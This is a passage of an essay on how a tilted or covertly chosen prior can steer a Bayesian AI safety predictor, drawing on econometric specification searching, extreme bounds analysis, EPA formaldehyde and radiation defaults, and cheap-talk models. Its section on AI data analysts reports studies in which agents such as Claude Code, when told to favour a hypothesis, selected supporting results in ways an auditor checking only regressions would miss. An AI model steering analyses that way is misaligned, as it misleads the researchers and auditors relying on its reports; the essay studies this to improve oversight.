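As a further safeguard, Bengio suggests in the 80,000 Hours interview that the system would put an interval around each probability to show its estimated reliability, and could reject questions it can't answer reliably. This helps with errors from an imperfect network. But in the published designs, the interval reflects uncertainty about the calculation, not about the prior, so a system with a tilted prior could report 0.019 with a narrow interval.

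The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, raises an older criticism of the programme, that anyone could turn such a predictor into an agent by asking which action would most probably achieve a goal. Bengio accepts that this is possible and now plans to do it deliberately. The agent would ask the Predictor how likely each action is to meet both the user's goal and a safety goal, and Bengio expects the same kind of mathematics to provide guarantees for the agent. If so, those guarantees would also depend on the assumption about the prior. An agent told to dispose of the company's stock of the compound safely might itself choose the full-scale release because it estimated the risk at 1.9%.

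A more basic doubt is whether the Bayesian approach adds much. If the prior ends up resembling the built-in preferences of ordinary neural networks, averaging over the posterior should give roughly the same answers as a large group of such networks, including their shared mistakes. A possible reply is that an explicit prior is easier to read and change. That helps auditors, who can't read an ordinary network's preferences in the same way, but the ease of changing a prior also helps anyone who wants to tamper with it.

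### A developer who believes the tilted prior

The assumption of neutrality is hardest to apply to a sincere developer. A chemist who really believes that such compounds rarely accumulate may set the same 1:99 prior as a colleague who only wants the release approved. In the 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues want the prior and the dataset to act as "purely epistemic inputs", meaning they should express beliefs about the world and not wishes about what the system will bring about. Only the chemist's prior seems to qualify, but because the colleague's is identical, examining the prior itself can't establish whether the assumption holds.

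The paper also describes a neutral prior as a broad one, such as a prior based on description length. Both versions of 1:99 fail that standard because neither comes from a general rule. The standard is easier to check, but it appears to rule out expert knowledge, and a guardrail built without chemists' knowledge would be poor.

Some of that knowledge could go into the dataset instead, if the chemist has records and not just a hunch. Suppose the chemist has records of 200 similar compounds, two of which accumulated. A system that starts with a uniform prior over the rate of accumulation would give the next compound a 3/202, or 1.5%, chance of accumulating, and would answer the release question with 0.023. That is close to what the chemist already believed, but now other people can inspect the records and dispute whether those compounds are similar enough.

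A company can covertly steer a predictor through an employee who sincerely believes in the prior they set. For example, it could interview twenty chemists and have the one with the most faith in dilution set the prior. That chemist would believe every number and could defend them all honestly under questioning. But the company would still have chosen the prior to get the answer it wanted, and the steering would be covert if it concealed how it picked the chemist.

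A developer can also reach a tilted prior by scrutinizing unwelcome arguments more closely than welcome ones. A developer who rechecks every study that suggests accumulation, but accepts every study that suggests dilution, may come to believe that the evidence supports 1:99. This is an honest error rather than covert steering, because nobody has hidden a reason, but the guardrail still returns 0.019.

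## Specification searching and extreme bounds in econometrics

Economists have long struggled with analysts who rework an analysis until they like the result. The main tool in economics, regression, estimates how one quantity changes with another while holding chosen control variables fixed. Analysts must choose which controls to use, which years to cover and how to measure each quantity. Specification searching means trying many combinations of these choices on the same data and reporting the one whose result the analyst prefers.

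Suppose the company also sells an older compound that is already in the drinking water of fifty towns. Its analyst regresses hospital admissions on the compound's concentration and always controls for income. With two further controls, smoking and age, each extra microgram per litre goes with 2 more admissions per 10,000 people. Towns with more of the compound also have more smokers, so leaving out smoking adds 3 to the estimate, because the regression attributes some of smoking's effect to the compound. The same towns have younger residents, so leaving out age subtracts 4. (These figures are invented, and they assume that smoking and age are otherwise unrelated.)

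| Controls besides income | Estimated effect of the compound |
|---|---|
| Smoking and age | 2 |
| Age only | 5 |
| Smoking only | −2 |
| Neither | 1 |

The company can report that the compound seems to keep people out of hospital, and a campaign group can report more than twice the harm estimated in the fullest regression. Both would be using real data and a standard method.

### Control variables as an undeclared prior

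The economist Edward Leamer made this practice notorious with his 1978 book, *Specification Searches*. A standard error measures how much an estimate would vary by chance, assuming the analyst planned and ran only one regression. According to Econlib's (2007) summary of the book's argument, analysts actually try several regressions and report their favourite, so the published standard errors are too small and the findings look more certain than they are.

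Leamer (1983), in *Let's Take the Con Out of Econometrics*, also connects the choice of regression to priors. Leaving age out of a regression is the same as fixing its coefficient at zero. In Bayesian terms, the analyst has put all the prior weight on age having no effect, which breaks Cromwell's rule. Readers of the published table see a list of controls but no prior. Leamer thought economists should stop claiming objectivity and declare such opinions.

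Leamer tells a story about a farmer who notices that crops grow better under trees where birds roost, and credits the droppings. A second farmer looks at the same data and credits the shade. If nobody has measured the light, the estimated effect of droppings is the true effect plus a bias of unknown size. Leamer splits the uncertainty about such an estimate into a sampling part, which shrinks as data accumulate, and a misspecification part, which doesn't. He calls the second part "a pure prior concept" because the data contain no information about the size of the bias. The bias resembles Gustafson's parameter λ, which has no effect on the data once φ is fixed.

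In Leamer's other illustration, a room of volunteers measures the width of a coin with rulers. Their average has a standard error of 0.013 millimetres. If the rulers might also share a bias of around 0.05 millimetres, the total uncertainty is about 0.052. Adding three more rooms of volunteers halves the standard error but lowers the total only to 0.050, so a much better estimate requires a more accurate instrument, such as a micrometer.

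An analyst may also think of a control only after seeing an unwelcome estimate. Leamer proposed discounting the evidence in such cases. The analyst states beforehand how large the bias might be, and must later give the new control a prior that agrees with that statement. Leamer admitted that he lacked the discipline to do this himself.

### Extreme bounds

His more practical proposal was to report how far a conclusion depends on the choice of controls. Extreme bounds analysis, in its simplest form, has four steps:

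1. Choose the coefficient of interest, such as the compound's effect on admissions.
2. Divide the other variables into those that every regression must include and "doubtful" ones that an analyst might leave out.
3. Run a regression for every permitted combination of the doubtful variables.
4. Find the lowest and highest estimates of the coefficient. If one is negative and the other positive, call the finding fragile.

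In the fifty-town example, every regression includes income, while smoking and age are doubtful variables that can each be included or left out. The four resulting regressions give estimates from −2 to 5, so the finding is fragile. Ten doubtful variables would require 1,024 regressions. Leamer's version also lets the analyst replace the doubtful variables with any weighted combination of them, which can widen the range further.

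Leamer tried it on his student Walter McManus's study of whether executions deter murder, which used data from 44 American states in 1950. When every variable was included, each execution appeared to prevent about 13 murders, with a standard error of about 7. Leamer then imagined five analysts who disagreed about which variables were important. Negative numbers in the table are murders prevented per execution.

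| Analyst | Variables treated as important | Lowest estimate | Highest estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right winger | Punishment | −22.56 | −0.86 |
| Rational maximizer | Punishment and economic conditions | −15.91 | −10.24 |
| Eye for an eye | Probability of execution | −28.66 | 1.91 |
| Bleeding heart | Economic conditions | −25.59 | 12.37 |
| Crime of passion | Economic and social conditions | −17.32 | 4.10 |

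The first two analysts can conclude that executions deter murder however they treat their doubtful variables, but the other three can't rule out that executions encourage it. Leamer concluded that any inference about deterrence from these data was too fragile to believe.

The setup partly determined the verdict. The bleeding heart and the crime-of-passion analyst treat the execution variable itself as doubtful. Dropping it sets its effect to zero, so their ranges had to include zero whatever the data showed. Still, the exercise lets readers see that the rational maximizer's confidence comes from insisting on the economic variables as well as the punishment ones, and argue about whether that is reasonable.

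### Who decides what is doubtful

In *What will take the con out of econometrics?* (1985), Michael McAleer, Adrian Pagan and Paul Volker agreed that applied econometrics was in a poor state, but objected that extreme bounds come from "highly arbitrary restrictions" on a model. In the example of the fifty towns, the estimates run from 2 to 5 if the analyst insists on controlling for age and treats only smoking as doubtful, which makes the harm look solid, but from −2 to 2 if the analyst insists on including smoking and treats age as doubtful, which makes it look fragile. A company that wants to cast doubt on its product's harm can therefore treat age as doubtful and present the result as a robustness check. In a separate paper with the same title, McAleer and Pagan describe this arbitrariness as an exact parallel to the selective reporting that the method was meant to replace.

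They also prove that the bounds are a function of the F-statistic for deleting variables, a standard measure of how much worse a regression fits without them. Wide bounds therefore tend to come from dropping variables that the regression needed, and the method gives the badly fitting regressions as much weight as those that fit well.

Log loss gives a rough measure of how much a restriction worsens the fit. If the errors are normal and their size is known, any restriction that moves an estimate by k standard errors from its value in the full regression raises total log loss by at least k²/2 nats. In the capital punishment data, moving the estimate from −13.22 to zero shifts it by 1.8 standard errors and raises log loss by at least 1.7 nats. The bleeding heart's highest estimate, 12.37, is 3.6 standard errors away and adds at least 6.3 nats. The full regression therefore makes the data over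 500 times more probable, so that estimate deserves little weight. But 1.7 nats is a factor of only about five, and a reader with moderate doubts about deterrence could reasonably keep them.

Leamer replied in a 1985 article that a conclusion is sturdy only if the set of assumptions is wide enough to be credible and the resulting range of estimates is narrow enough to be useful. He had already tried a narrower set of priors on the execution data and found the answer still inconclusive. This defends his verdict on deterrence reasonably well, but it doesn't answer the objection that someone has to decide which set of assumptions is credible.

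*Sensitivity analyses of the deterrence hypothesis* continued the argument over executions by applying extreme bounds to well-known models of demand, production and investment in education to expose flaws in the method. Joshua Angrist and Jörn-Steffen Pischke were later more sympathetic. According to The Incidental Economist's *Leamer's EconTalk Interview*, they agreed with Leamer's diagnosis but not necessarily with his prescription. They put more faith in better research designs, which is close to Leamer's own advice about the micrometer.

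### Four million regressions on economic growth

The most famous use of extreme bounds concerns why some countries grow faster than others. By the early 1990s economists had linked growth to dozens of variables, usually with different controls each time. Ross Levine and David Renelt tested these links in *A sensitivity analysis of cross-country growth regressions*, published in 1992. Every regression included a country's initial income, the share of income it invested, its secondary school enrolment and its population growth, plus up to three other variables from a pool. A variable failed if its lower bound, two standard errors below the lowest estimate, was negative and its upper bound, two standard errors above the highest estimate, was positive. Almost every policy indicator failed, and the investment share was one of the few variables that passed.

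Many readers took this to mean that the whole literature had found nothing. Sala-i-Martin (1997), in *I Just Ran Four Million Regressions*, suspected that the test was at fault. He included income, life expectancy and primary school enrolment in 1960 in every regression. For each of 59 other variables, he ran 30,856 regressions, one for every possible trio of the remaining 58. Only one of the 59 passed the extreme bounds test: the share of Confucians in the population, which mostly just identifies the fast-growing economies of East Asia.

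He then looked at all the estimates, not just the two extremes. For each regression he calculated how much of the estimate's probability distribution lay on one side of zero, and he averaged these figures, giving more weight to regressions that fitted better. On this weighted average, 21 of the 59 variables had at least 95% of the distribution on one side of zero.

The two studies disagree mainly because they used different tests, although their fixed variables also differed. When Sala-i-Martin applied the pessimistic test, he got the pessimistic result too. One regression in thirty thousand is enough for a variable to fail that test, so running more regressions makes failure more likely. In the clearest case, the test labelled initial income non-robust even though its effect was statistically significant in all but 7 of 32,509 regressions.

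An average that gives more weight to better-fitting regressions can mislead, because a regression can fit well for a bad reason, such as growth causing one of its supposed causes. When Sala-i-Martin weighted all the regressions equally, four of the 21 variables, including war and the number of revolutions and coups, dropped below 95%. The results also depend on which variables are included in every regression. Public investment had a positive but insignificant average coefficient at first, and a significantly negative one once he added total investment to every regression.

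Steel and Ley (1999), in *We Just Averaged over Two Trillion Cross-Country Growth Regressions*, used Bayesian averaging and agreed with Sala-i-Martin that some variables matter, but the variables they found most useful differed substantially from his. In 2004 Sala-i-Martin, Gernot Doppelhofer and Ronald Miller reported that 18 of 67 variables were robustly related to growth, according to the abstract in the University of Cambridge's *Bayesian Model Averaging*. One odd regression affects an average less than it affects a pair of bounds, but anyone who can choose the pool of variables or the weights can still influence the answer.

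### Specification curves and many analysts

A specification curve presents the same information without reducing it to one verdict. The analyst lists every defensible choice, runs all the combinations, and plots the estimates from lowest to highest, with the choices behind each one marked underneath. Readers can see whether one estimate in thousands is negative or a third of them are, and which choices produce the negative ones, but only among the choices the analyst listed.

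In many-analyst studies, the organizers give independent teams the same data and the same question, let each team choose how to analyze the data, and compare the answers. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) describes a well-known 2018 example in which 29 teams examined whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty teams found significant evidence of bias and nine didn't.

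One project asked 73 research teams whether immigration reduces public support for the welfare state. In 2026, George Borjas and Nate Breznau compared the teams' results with the researchers' stated politics. Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, report that teams in favor of immigration tended to find that it increased support, while teams against it tended to find that it reduced support. For each percentage point of immigration, the two groups' average estimates of the change in support differed by 2.8 percentage points.

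This doesn't show that anyone cheated. The teams' final verdicts also moved much less than their estimates. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 2 of the 24 most anti-immigration teams declared the hypothesis supported, the same number as among 24 neutral teams.

### AI systems as data analysts

AI agents can now run studies like these in minutes, and researchers can read every regression an agent tried, whereas human teams rarely record all of theirs. In 2026, several groups used agents to test whether a preferred conclusion changes the analysis.

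Miao and colleagues gave agents one of two opposing beliefs on a question, such as whether coffee is good for health, and told all of them to analyse the data rigorously, without asking for a particular result. Each agent fitted 100 models in ten rounds, looking at the results as it went, and then chose one to report. On the immigration question, agents with opposite beliefs reported effects that differed 72% as much as the human teams' had. A smaller gap appeared even when the researchers scrambled the data to remove any relation between immigration and welfare attitudes.

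In the first round, the two groups of agents got nearly identical results. Their results diverged as they saw more estimates and decided what to try next, and diverged further when they picked a model to report. The pro-immigration agents more often measured immigration by new arrivals, which tended to give positive effects. The anti-immigration agents more often used the total number of immigrants, which tended to give negative effects.

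Reviewers found no major errors in most of the reports. A second AI passed 86% of the 160 reports, with no significant difference between the two sides. Human experts checked 40 analyses, and at least two of the three reviewers agreed for 31 of them.

In about 5,000 runs on three datasets, Bertran and colleagues found that telling an AI agent a hypothesis was plausible or implausible changed its conclusions only modestly, while encouraging it to search for support had a much larger effect. The share of agents declaring the hypothesis supported was 34 to 66 percentage points higher under the strongest encouragement than among sceptical agents, depending on the dataset. An AI auditor with access to complete transcripts rejected 57% of the runs with the strongest encouragement and 23% of neutral runs, which narrowed the gap but didn't eliminate it.

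Alizadeh and colleagues used the immigration data again, running Claude Code and Codex 20 times each under each set of instructions. Telling the agents that they believed immigration reduces support for social policies changed the agents' methods but not their average estimates. When the agents were instead told to select the results that best matched the hypothesis, the number of runs supporting it rose from 2 to 18 for Claude Code, but only from 3 to 5 for Codex. Claude Code mostly did this by leaving out of its plan any rule for what would count as support. Its estimates hardly changed, so an auditor who looked only at the regressions would have missed almost all of the steering.

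Oddly, a stated belief moved the estimates in Miao and colleagues' immigration experiment but not in Alizadeh and colleagues'. The experiments used different models, and Miao and colleagues compared two opposing beliefs, while Alizadeh and colleagues compared one belief with none. Probably more important, Miao's agents had to work through ten rounds of results and then report a single model, which gave a preference many chances to affect the result. Alizadeh and colleagues averaged over everything their agents ran. If so, a developer trying to limit this bias should worry most about the points at which an agent sees results and then makes a choice.

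Searching can mislead even when the analyst has no preferred conclusion. *Recursively Self-Improving LLM Agents with Causality-Driven Exploration* (2026) had eleven language models look for the best way to adjust data from experiments in which the true effect was zero. A single planned analysis should report a false effect about 5% of the time. When the models searched the full data over ten rounds, they reported a false effect in 9.6% to 12.5% of experiments. The rate was 5.4% to 7.9% when they had to fix each analysis before seeing the next batch of data, a form of pre-registration.

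### What rerunning the data can catch

An auditor who suspects a specification search can check for one if the data are available, but has to run the alternative regressions as well as the published one. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) points out that a result can reproduce perfectly even though somebody selected its settings for the conclusion they gave. Suppose the full regression's estimate of 2 for the fifty towns has a standard error of 1. The company's estimate of −2 is then four standard errors away, so its regression has a total log loss at least 8 nats higher than the full regression's, and putting age back in exposes the problem.

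Miao and colleagues measure this with what they call the m-value. They have AI agents with varied beliefs generate thousands of acceptable analyses of the same data. The m-value is twice the share of these analyses whose results are at least as extreme as the published result, in the same direction. A small m-value means that the published analysis is unusual among those that somebody could have reported. Of the human teams' statistically significant results on immigration, 40% had an m-value below 0.05. Generating the comparison set cost about $100. *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics* (Shin, 2026) adds a different check by testing the chosen specification on data that the agent never saw during its search.

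None of this works on the release question, because every prior weight on accumulation fits the clean records of small releases equally well. Rerunning the system with other weights, or testing it on records held back from the same releases, wouldn't reveal a tilted prior.

To calculate an m-value, an auditor would need a list of acceptable priors and would have to decide how often each one appears on it. Suppose one auditor treats every weight on accumulation between 0 and 1 as equally likely. A weight of 1% then has an m-value of 0.02 and looks suspicious. A second auditor compares description lengths and treats every difference as equally likely, from the accumulation account being ten bits longer than the dilution account to its being ten bits shorter. A weight of 1% then corresponds to an accumulation account 6.6 bits longer, which has an m-value of 0.34 and looks ordinary. The company's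 customers can't determine from the records of small releases which auditor to believe.

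## Default assumptions for low doses in risk regulation

Regulators of toxic chemicals face the same gap in the data as the company's customers, but the US Toxic Substances Control Act still requires the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to decide whether a chemical it evaluates presents an unreasonable risk. Laboratories look for tumours in animals given high doses, because an experiment on a few hundred rats can detect only common effects. Most people are exposed to far lower doses, where the estimated risk depends on how an assessor extends the dose-response curve below the lowest dose tested.

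### From high doses to low ones

Assessors often begin with the dose that gives tumours to an extra 10% of animals. To be cautious, they take the lower end of the confidence interval around that dose, which makes the chemical look more potent. They call the result the point of departure. Suppose it is 10 milligrams per kilogram of body weight per day, and people receive 0.001. A straight line from that point to zero has a slope of 0.1/10, or 0.01, so the extra risk at the human dose is

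0.01 × 0.001 = 0.00001

or 1 in 100,000. If the chemical instead has a threshold, a dose below which it causes no cancer, and 0.001 lies below it, the extra risk is zero. For simplicity, every curve in the table passes through the point of departure.

| Shape of the curve | Extra risk at 5 mg/kg/day | Extra risk at 0.001 mg/kg/day |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line to zero | 5% | 1 in 100,000 |
| Proportional to the square of the dose | 2.5% | 1 in a billion |
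| Straight line to a threshold at 0.01 | 4.995% | None |

In practice, rat experiments can't show which curve is right. In a group of 50 rats at half the dose, the straight line and the threshold curve both predict 2.5 extra rats with tumours, and the squared curve predicts 1.25. Nobody could choose between them from counts that small. Testing the human dose directly wouldn't help either, because if 1% of rats develop the tumour anyway, researchers would need more than a billion rats in each group for a good chance of noticing an extra 1 case in 100,000.

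A Bayesian assessor who averaged the straight line and the threshold curve, with weight w on the line, would estimate an extra risk of w × 1 in 100,000. If the regulator's limit is one in a million, the chemical fails only when w is above 10%.

### Defaults and departure rules

US agencies handle this by setting default assumptions, which assessors use when the evidence doesn't settle a question, unless someone produces evidence good enough to justify departing from them. The approach owes much to a 1983 report by the US National Research Council, *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government*. Its committee pointed out that assessors have to fill many gaps in the science with choices that are partly matters of policy. It recommended that agencies write guidelines for those choices, so that assessors wouldn't make them anew for each chemical. It also recommended that agencies keep the estimate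 of a risk separate from the decision about what to do.

The council's 1994 report, *Science and Judgment in Risk Assessment*, supported EPA's continued use of defaults but urged the agency to explain each one and state what would justify abandoning it. The committee couldn't agree on how much evidence that should require. One member, Adam Finkel, argued for "plausible conservatism", which keeps a protective default until the case against it is strong. Roger McClellan and Warner North wanted assessors to make fuller use of the available science, even if it was incomplete.

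Under EPA's 2005 cancer guidelines, the choice depends on the mode of action, the sequence of biological events by which a chemical causes cancer. Assessors draw the straight line if the chemical damages DNA directly, if people's existing exposure is already close to levels that set off the early steps towards cancer, or if nobody has established the mode of action. They may assume a nonlinear curve, such as one with a threshold, only if the evidence establishes a mode of action that isn't linear at low doses and the chemical shows no mutagenic or similar activity that would suggest linearity. If both approaches have real support, they can present both. Assessors are also supposed to analyse the available evidence first and use a default only where a gap remains, which is somewhat closer to McClellan and North's position.

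Assessors can use the linear default without believing that the true curve is a straight line. If the default were taken literally as a prior, it would put all the probability on the line and break Cromwell's rule. The departure rule lets assessors respond to evidence, roughly as updating does for a Bayesian. More tumour counts at high doses won't trigger a departure, which requires evidence about mechanism, such as whether cells start dividing abnormally only after injury, and an assumption that links the mechanism to the curve at low doses.

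Unlike a tilted prior, a default is something the agency declares, applies to every chemical and fixes before the case begins. When the agency wrote its 2005 guidelines, it couldn't know which chemicals would matter in 2030, but it did know which large assessments were under way, including formaldehyde's, so nobody can assume it was indifferent to every result.

### Whether a protective default is biased

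A protective default is usually biased in the statistical sense. Suppose 100 chemicals have the numbers in the table and a million people are exposed to each. Suppose also that 30 of the chemicals follow the straight line, while the other 70 cause no cancers at that dose. The default predicts 10 cancers per chemical, or 1,000 in all, but the true total is 300. Defenders of the default reply that wrongly approving a carcinogen is worse than wrongly restricting a harmless chemical.

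That is a good reason for caution, but decision theorists would normally apply it by setting a stricter limit for action and leaving the probability alone. An inflated probability can mislead people who use it for something else. For example, if a manufacturer replaces a chemical that has an alarming linear estimate with one that nobody has tested for cancer, the replacement may look safer but be more dangerous.

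However, a stricter limit can't fully replace a default. The company's 5% limit applies in the same way to a risk estimate of 1.9% whether the estimate comes from a thousand similar releases or from somebody's guess of 1:99. A limit below 1.9% would block the release in both cases. A protective default adds caution specifically where knowledge is lacking, and it isn't covert if it is published.

### Formaldehyde

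EPA has been arguing about formaldehyde since the 1980s. Manufacturers use it in plastics, paints, adhesives and the resins that bind particleboard. US companies make or import one to five billion pounds of it a year. Fires, human bodies and decaying leaves also give it off. EPA classified it as a probable human carcinogen in 1987, and the US National Toxicology Program listed it as a known one in 2011.

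Scientists have two main accounts of how formaldehyde causes cancer in the nose and upper throat. In one, formaldehyde injures the cells lining the nose, and the rapid growth of replacements leads to cancer. Concentrations too low to injure cells would then be harmless. In the other, formaldehyde also causes mutations directly, so any amount adds some risk. A large rat study published in 1983 found many nasal tumours at about 15 parts per million (ppm), very few at 6 and none at 2. This steep rise suggests that injury matters a great deal at high doses, but the study can't rule out a small additional risk proportional to dose.

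More elaborate models haven't removed the ambiguity. In 2004 Rory Conolly and colleagues, at an institute funded by chemical companies, modelled the nasal tissue in detail and estimated a negligible human risk at ordinary exposures. Kenny Crump and colleagues replied in 2008 that slight changes to the assumed behaviour of precancerous cells raised the estimate by orders of magnitude, and that the data couldn't rule those changes out.

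EPA's Integrated Risk Information System (IRIS), which produces toxicity figures for the whole agency, used the linear approach. According to Chemical Processing's *EPA's Formaldehyde U-Turn Sparks Battle Over Science and Safety*, the programme issued its original cancer estimate for formaldehyde in 1990 and a draft revision in 2010. A National Academies panel criticised the draft's methods in 2011, and EPA finished the revision only in August 2024. Its upper estimate, based on cancers among industrial workers, was an extra lifetime risk of about 1.1 in 100,000 for each microgram of formaldehyde per cubic metre of air. In January 2025 EPA published a risk evaluation that relied on this work and found an unreasonable risk to workers and consumers.

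Eleven months later, under a new administration, the agency proposed to abandon the linear estimate. EPA's *Formaldehyde; Updated Draft Risk Calculation Memorandum* (2025) argues that formaldehyde irritates the eyes and nose at concentrations too low to start the injury that leads to cancer, so a limit that prevents irritation also prevents cancer. The draft gives no separate cancer figure and treats 0.3 ppm, about 370 micrograms per cubic metre, as protective for exposures of any length.

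For someone who breathed 0.3 ppm continuously for a lifetime, the extra cancer risk would be up to about 4 in 1,000 using the IRIS slope (370 × 1.1 in 100,000), but negligible under the threshold assumption. Few people have that much exposure, but under the straight-line assumption, the concentration that carries a one-in-a-million risk is about 4,000 times lower than 0.3 ppm.

The irritation limit changed too. The January evaluation started from 0.5 ppm and divided by 3 to allow for sensitive people, giving 0.17 ppm. The December draft starts from 0.3 ppm and divides by 1, so the limit stays at 0.3 ppm. This raises the limit by 80%, although the lower starting point makes the change look stricter. EPA reports that none of its four volunteer studies found effects from constant exposure at or below 0.5 ppm, but the table in the same notice lists discomfort at 0.24 and 0.4 ppm in one of those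 studies, after the first two hours.

The threshold account has serious scientific support. The agency's Science Advisory Committee on Chemicals reported in 2024 that most of the information presented to it favoured a threshold, and Health Canada and the World Health Organization had reached similar views years earlier. Christopher Frey, who ran EPA's research office from 2022 to 2024, told Chemical Processing that the committee wasn't unanimous and that reviewing the IRIS figures was the National Academies' job. EPA replies that the Academies' panel never independently assessed the hazard.

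The draft is weakest on the rule for departing from the default. The advisory committee concluded that the injury mechanism "predominates", but under the 2005 guidelines a chemical that also causes mutations may still require straight-line extrapolation. Frey says EPA's own scientists found that formaldehyde does cause mutations. Even if that pathway contributed just 1% of the IRIS slope, the risk at 0.3 ppm would be about 4 in 100,000, well above one in a million. The committee answered that preventing irritation would also protect against any other mechanism, but that can't be completely true if the mutation pathway has no threshold.

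Lynn Bergeson, a lawyer who writes for Chemical Processing, raises a different objection to the old figures. Bergeson argues that formaldehyde is so common that nasopharyngeal cancer would be far more frequent if they were right. At a steady 20 micrograms per cubic metre, the IRIS slope predicts up to about 2 extra cases per 10,000 lifetimes, so cancer registries could in principle show that the slope is too steep, but not that it is zero, because a gentler straight line would fit the same data.

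The parties' interests are easy to see. The American Chemistry Council, the industry's main lobby, has fought tighter limits since 2010, sued over the IRIS review in 2023, and welcomed the draft. Wood-products companies would also benefit from looser workplace limits. *EPA's proposed changes to its formaldehyde risk evaluation echo chemical industry demands* (2025), from university researchers at the UCSF Program on Reproductive Health and the Environment, complains that the new calculation mirrors lobbyists' comments. *The Trump Administration's Pro-Cancer Agenda* (2026), from the environmental campaign group NRDC, objects that former industry lobbyists and lawyers now oversee the agency's policy on toxic chemicals.

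EPA accuses its previous leadership of ordering staff to use the IRIS values despite the reviewers' criticism. Frey accuses the present leadership of being willing to "shop around for an answer that favors preferred stakeholders". Both complaints describe something close to specification searching, except that the choice is among review panels rather than regressions.

The public comment period closed on 2 February 2026, and the National Law Review reported afterwards that the draft was still under consideration. In October NRDC still described the change as an effort that might or might not succeed. EPA maintains its overall finding of unreasonable risk and is preparing rules for the chemical, but under the draft, workers' inhalation of the chemical would no longer count towards that finding for five uses, including recycling and laboratory chemicals.

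### Low-dose radiation

Radiation regulators use the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that cancer risk rises in proportion to dose, however small the dose. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has long combined this model with fixed dose limits and the ALARA principle ("as low as reasonably achievable"), which requires operators to keep trying to reduce doses that are already within the limits.

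The commission rejected a petition against the linear model in 2021. President Trump's executive order of May 2025 called the model flawed and told the commission to reconsider it and ALARA. The commission's proposed rule came out on 15 July 2026. It removes ALARA but keeps the linear model, on the ground that no alternative with enough scientific consensus is ready for use. Holland & Knight (2026) describe the rule as potentially the biggest revision of the commission's radiation standards since 1991.

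Under the looser rules described in *How could loosened radiation exposure rules affect public health?* (Pappas, 2026), the public limit would stay at 100 millirems a year above background. Operators wouldn't have to reduce public doses that were already below 25 millirems, and between 25 and 100 they could weigh the costs against the benefits. They now aim to keep the dose from power-plant wastewater to 3 millirems or less. The commission calculates that 100 millirems a year raises a person's lifetime risk of dying of cancer from 20% to 20.35%. If the added risk is proportional to dose, 25 millirems adds about 9 deaths per 10,000 people and 3 millirems adds about 1, but neither adds any if radiation is harmless below a threshold higher than 25 millirems.

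The commission therefore proposes to keep its risk estimate and change how much risk operators may leave in place, while EPA's draft on formaldehyde changes the estimate itself. Either change can allow more exposure, but critics of the radiation proposal can use the commission's own model to work out how many deaths it might permit, whereas the formaldehyde draft gives no cancer risk figure for such a calculation.

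Experts disagree about the practical effect. Emily Caffrey, a health physicist at the University of Alabama at Birmingham, told Pappas that operators had pushed doses as low as possible and lost sight of the word "reasonably". Amir Bahadori, who directs the nuclear engineering programme at Kansas State University, doubts that doses will stay low without pressure to reduce them. The estimated savings of $9.53 million a year for the whole industry look small beside the cost of a reactor.

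The Department of Energy has already dropped ALARA for the facilities it regulates. Comments on the commission's proposal closed on 31 August 2026, and the American Institute of Physics reported that officials expected to issue final rules in November. In October, NRDC still called the elimination of ALARA a proposal.

### Policy inside the science

Critics object that defaults make policy look like a scientific result. A risk figure of 1 in 100,000 looks like a measurement, and few newspaper readers will know that it came from an assumption. Industry witnesses made a similar complaint to Congress in January 2026, arguing that conservative assumptions used without real exposure data were harming American competitiveness.

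This is a strong argument for publishing the risk under each plausible curve, but a weaker one for getting rid of defaults, because assuming a threshold until somebody proves otherwise is also a policy choice. If that assumption is wrong, it harms the people exposed, while a mistaken straight line burdens manufacturers and their customers.

Defenders argue that without a default, every chemical would lead to a separate dispute, and the side with the most money and the most at stake would usually be best equipped for it. The formaldehyde case only partly supports this argument. The default didn't prevent decades of dispute, and EPA took 34 years to replace its 1990 cancer estimate. But it gave outsiders a written standard for judging the 2025 draft. Without one, they could only have objected that they disliked the curve the agency chose.

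### A default for the release question

A developer could write a similar rule for a predictor's choice among equally fitting hypotheses. The rule would need a trigger, because giving weight to every imaginable harm would block almost everything. EPA's straight line applies only once there is evidence that a chemical causes cancer at some dose. For the industrial compound, the trigger could be the animal trial's finding of harm at a high dose.

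Suppose a rule requires the system to give accumulation a weight of at least 10% when a substance harms animals at high doses and no release has yet reached the proposed scale. The answer to the release question becomes 0.01 + 0.89 × 0.1, or 0.099, and the company holds off on the release. To justify a lower weight, the company would have to supply evidence of a kind the rule listed beforehand, such as laboratory tests of how the compound moves through sediment.

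The 10% may not be what anyone believes, so the rule would conflict with Bengio and colleagues' requirement that a prior express only beliefs about the world. The developer could meet both aims by having the Predictor report 0.019, based on the chemists' own weights, while the guardrail acts on 0.099, based on the default. Customers could then see how much of the caution came from policy. The company would still have a strong incentive to argue that its sediment tests met the standard, and to look for experts who agreed.

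## Taking advice from a possibly biased expert

A regulator who gets an estimate of 0.019 from a predictor built by someone else may have no published default to compare it with. The regulator must decide how far to trust the estimate, knowing that the predictor's supplier might want the release to go ahead. Economists have studied this kind of decision since the early 1980s, mostly with human advisers such as doctors and stock analysts in mind.

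### Why biased advice becomes vague

In the basic model, from Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), a sender knows something that a receiver doesn't and sends a message before the receiver acts. Economists call the message cheap talk when sending it has no direct effect on payoffs and nobody can verify it. Given the same facts, the sender and the receiver would choose different actions, and b is the gap between those actions.

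Suppose the regulator must set an annual limit on releases of the compound, from 0 to 1,000 tonnes. The manufacturer's chemist knows the right limit, meaning the one the regulator would choose with full information. The regulator considers every value in the range equally likely to be right. The chemist wants a limit 50 tonnes above the right one, so b is 0.05 on a scale where 1,000 tonnes equals 1. Each side's loss is the square of the difference between the limit set and the limit that side wants.

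If the regulator believed exact figures, the chemist would add 50 tonnes to each of them. A regulator who expected this would subtract 50, so the chemist would add 100, and so on. Exact figures can't keep a stable meaning, but ranges can if the chemist never gains by naming the wrong one. This requires the chemist to be indifferent at the boundary between two ranges. The regulator responds to each range by setting the limit at its midpoint, so the chemist's preferred limit at the boundary, which is b above it, must lie halfway between the two midpoints. If the lower range has length L₁ and the upper one L₂, the halfway point is (L₂ − L₁)/4 above the boundary, which gives

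L₂ = L₁ + 4b

Each range is therefore longer than the one below it by 4b. If N ranges fill the scale from 0 to 1, the lowest has length

L₁ = (1 − 2N(N − 1)b) / N

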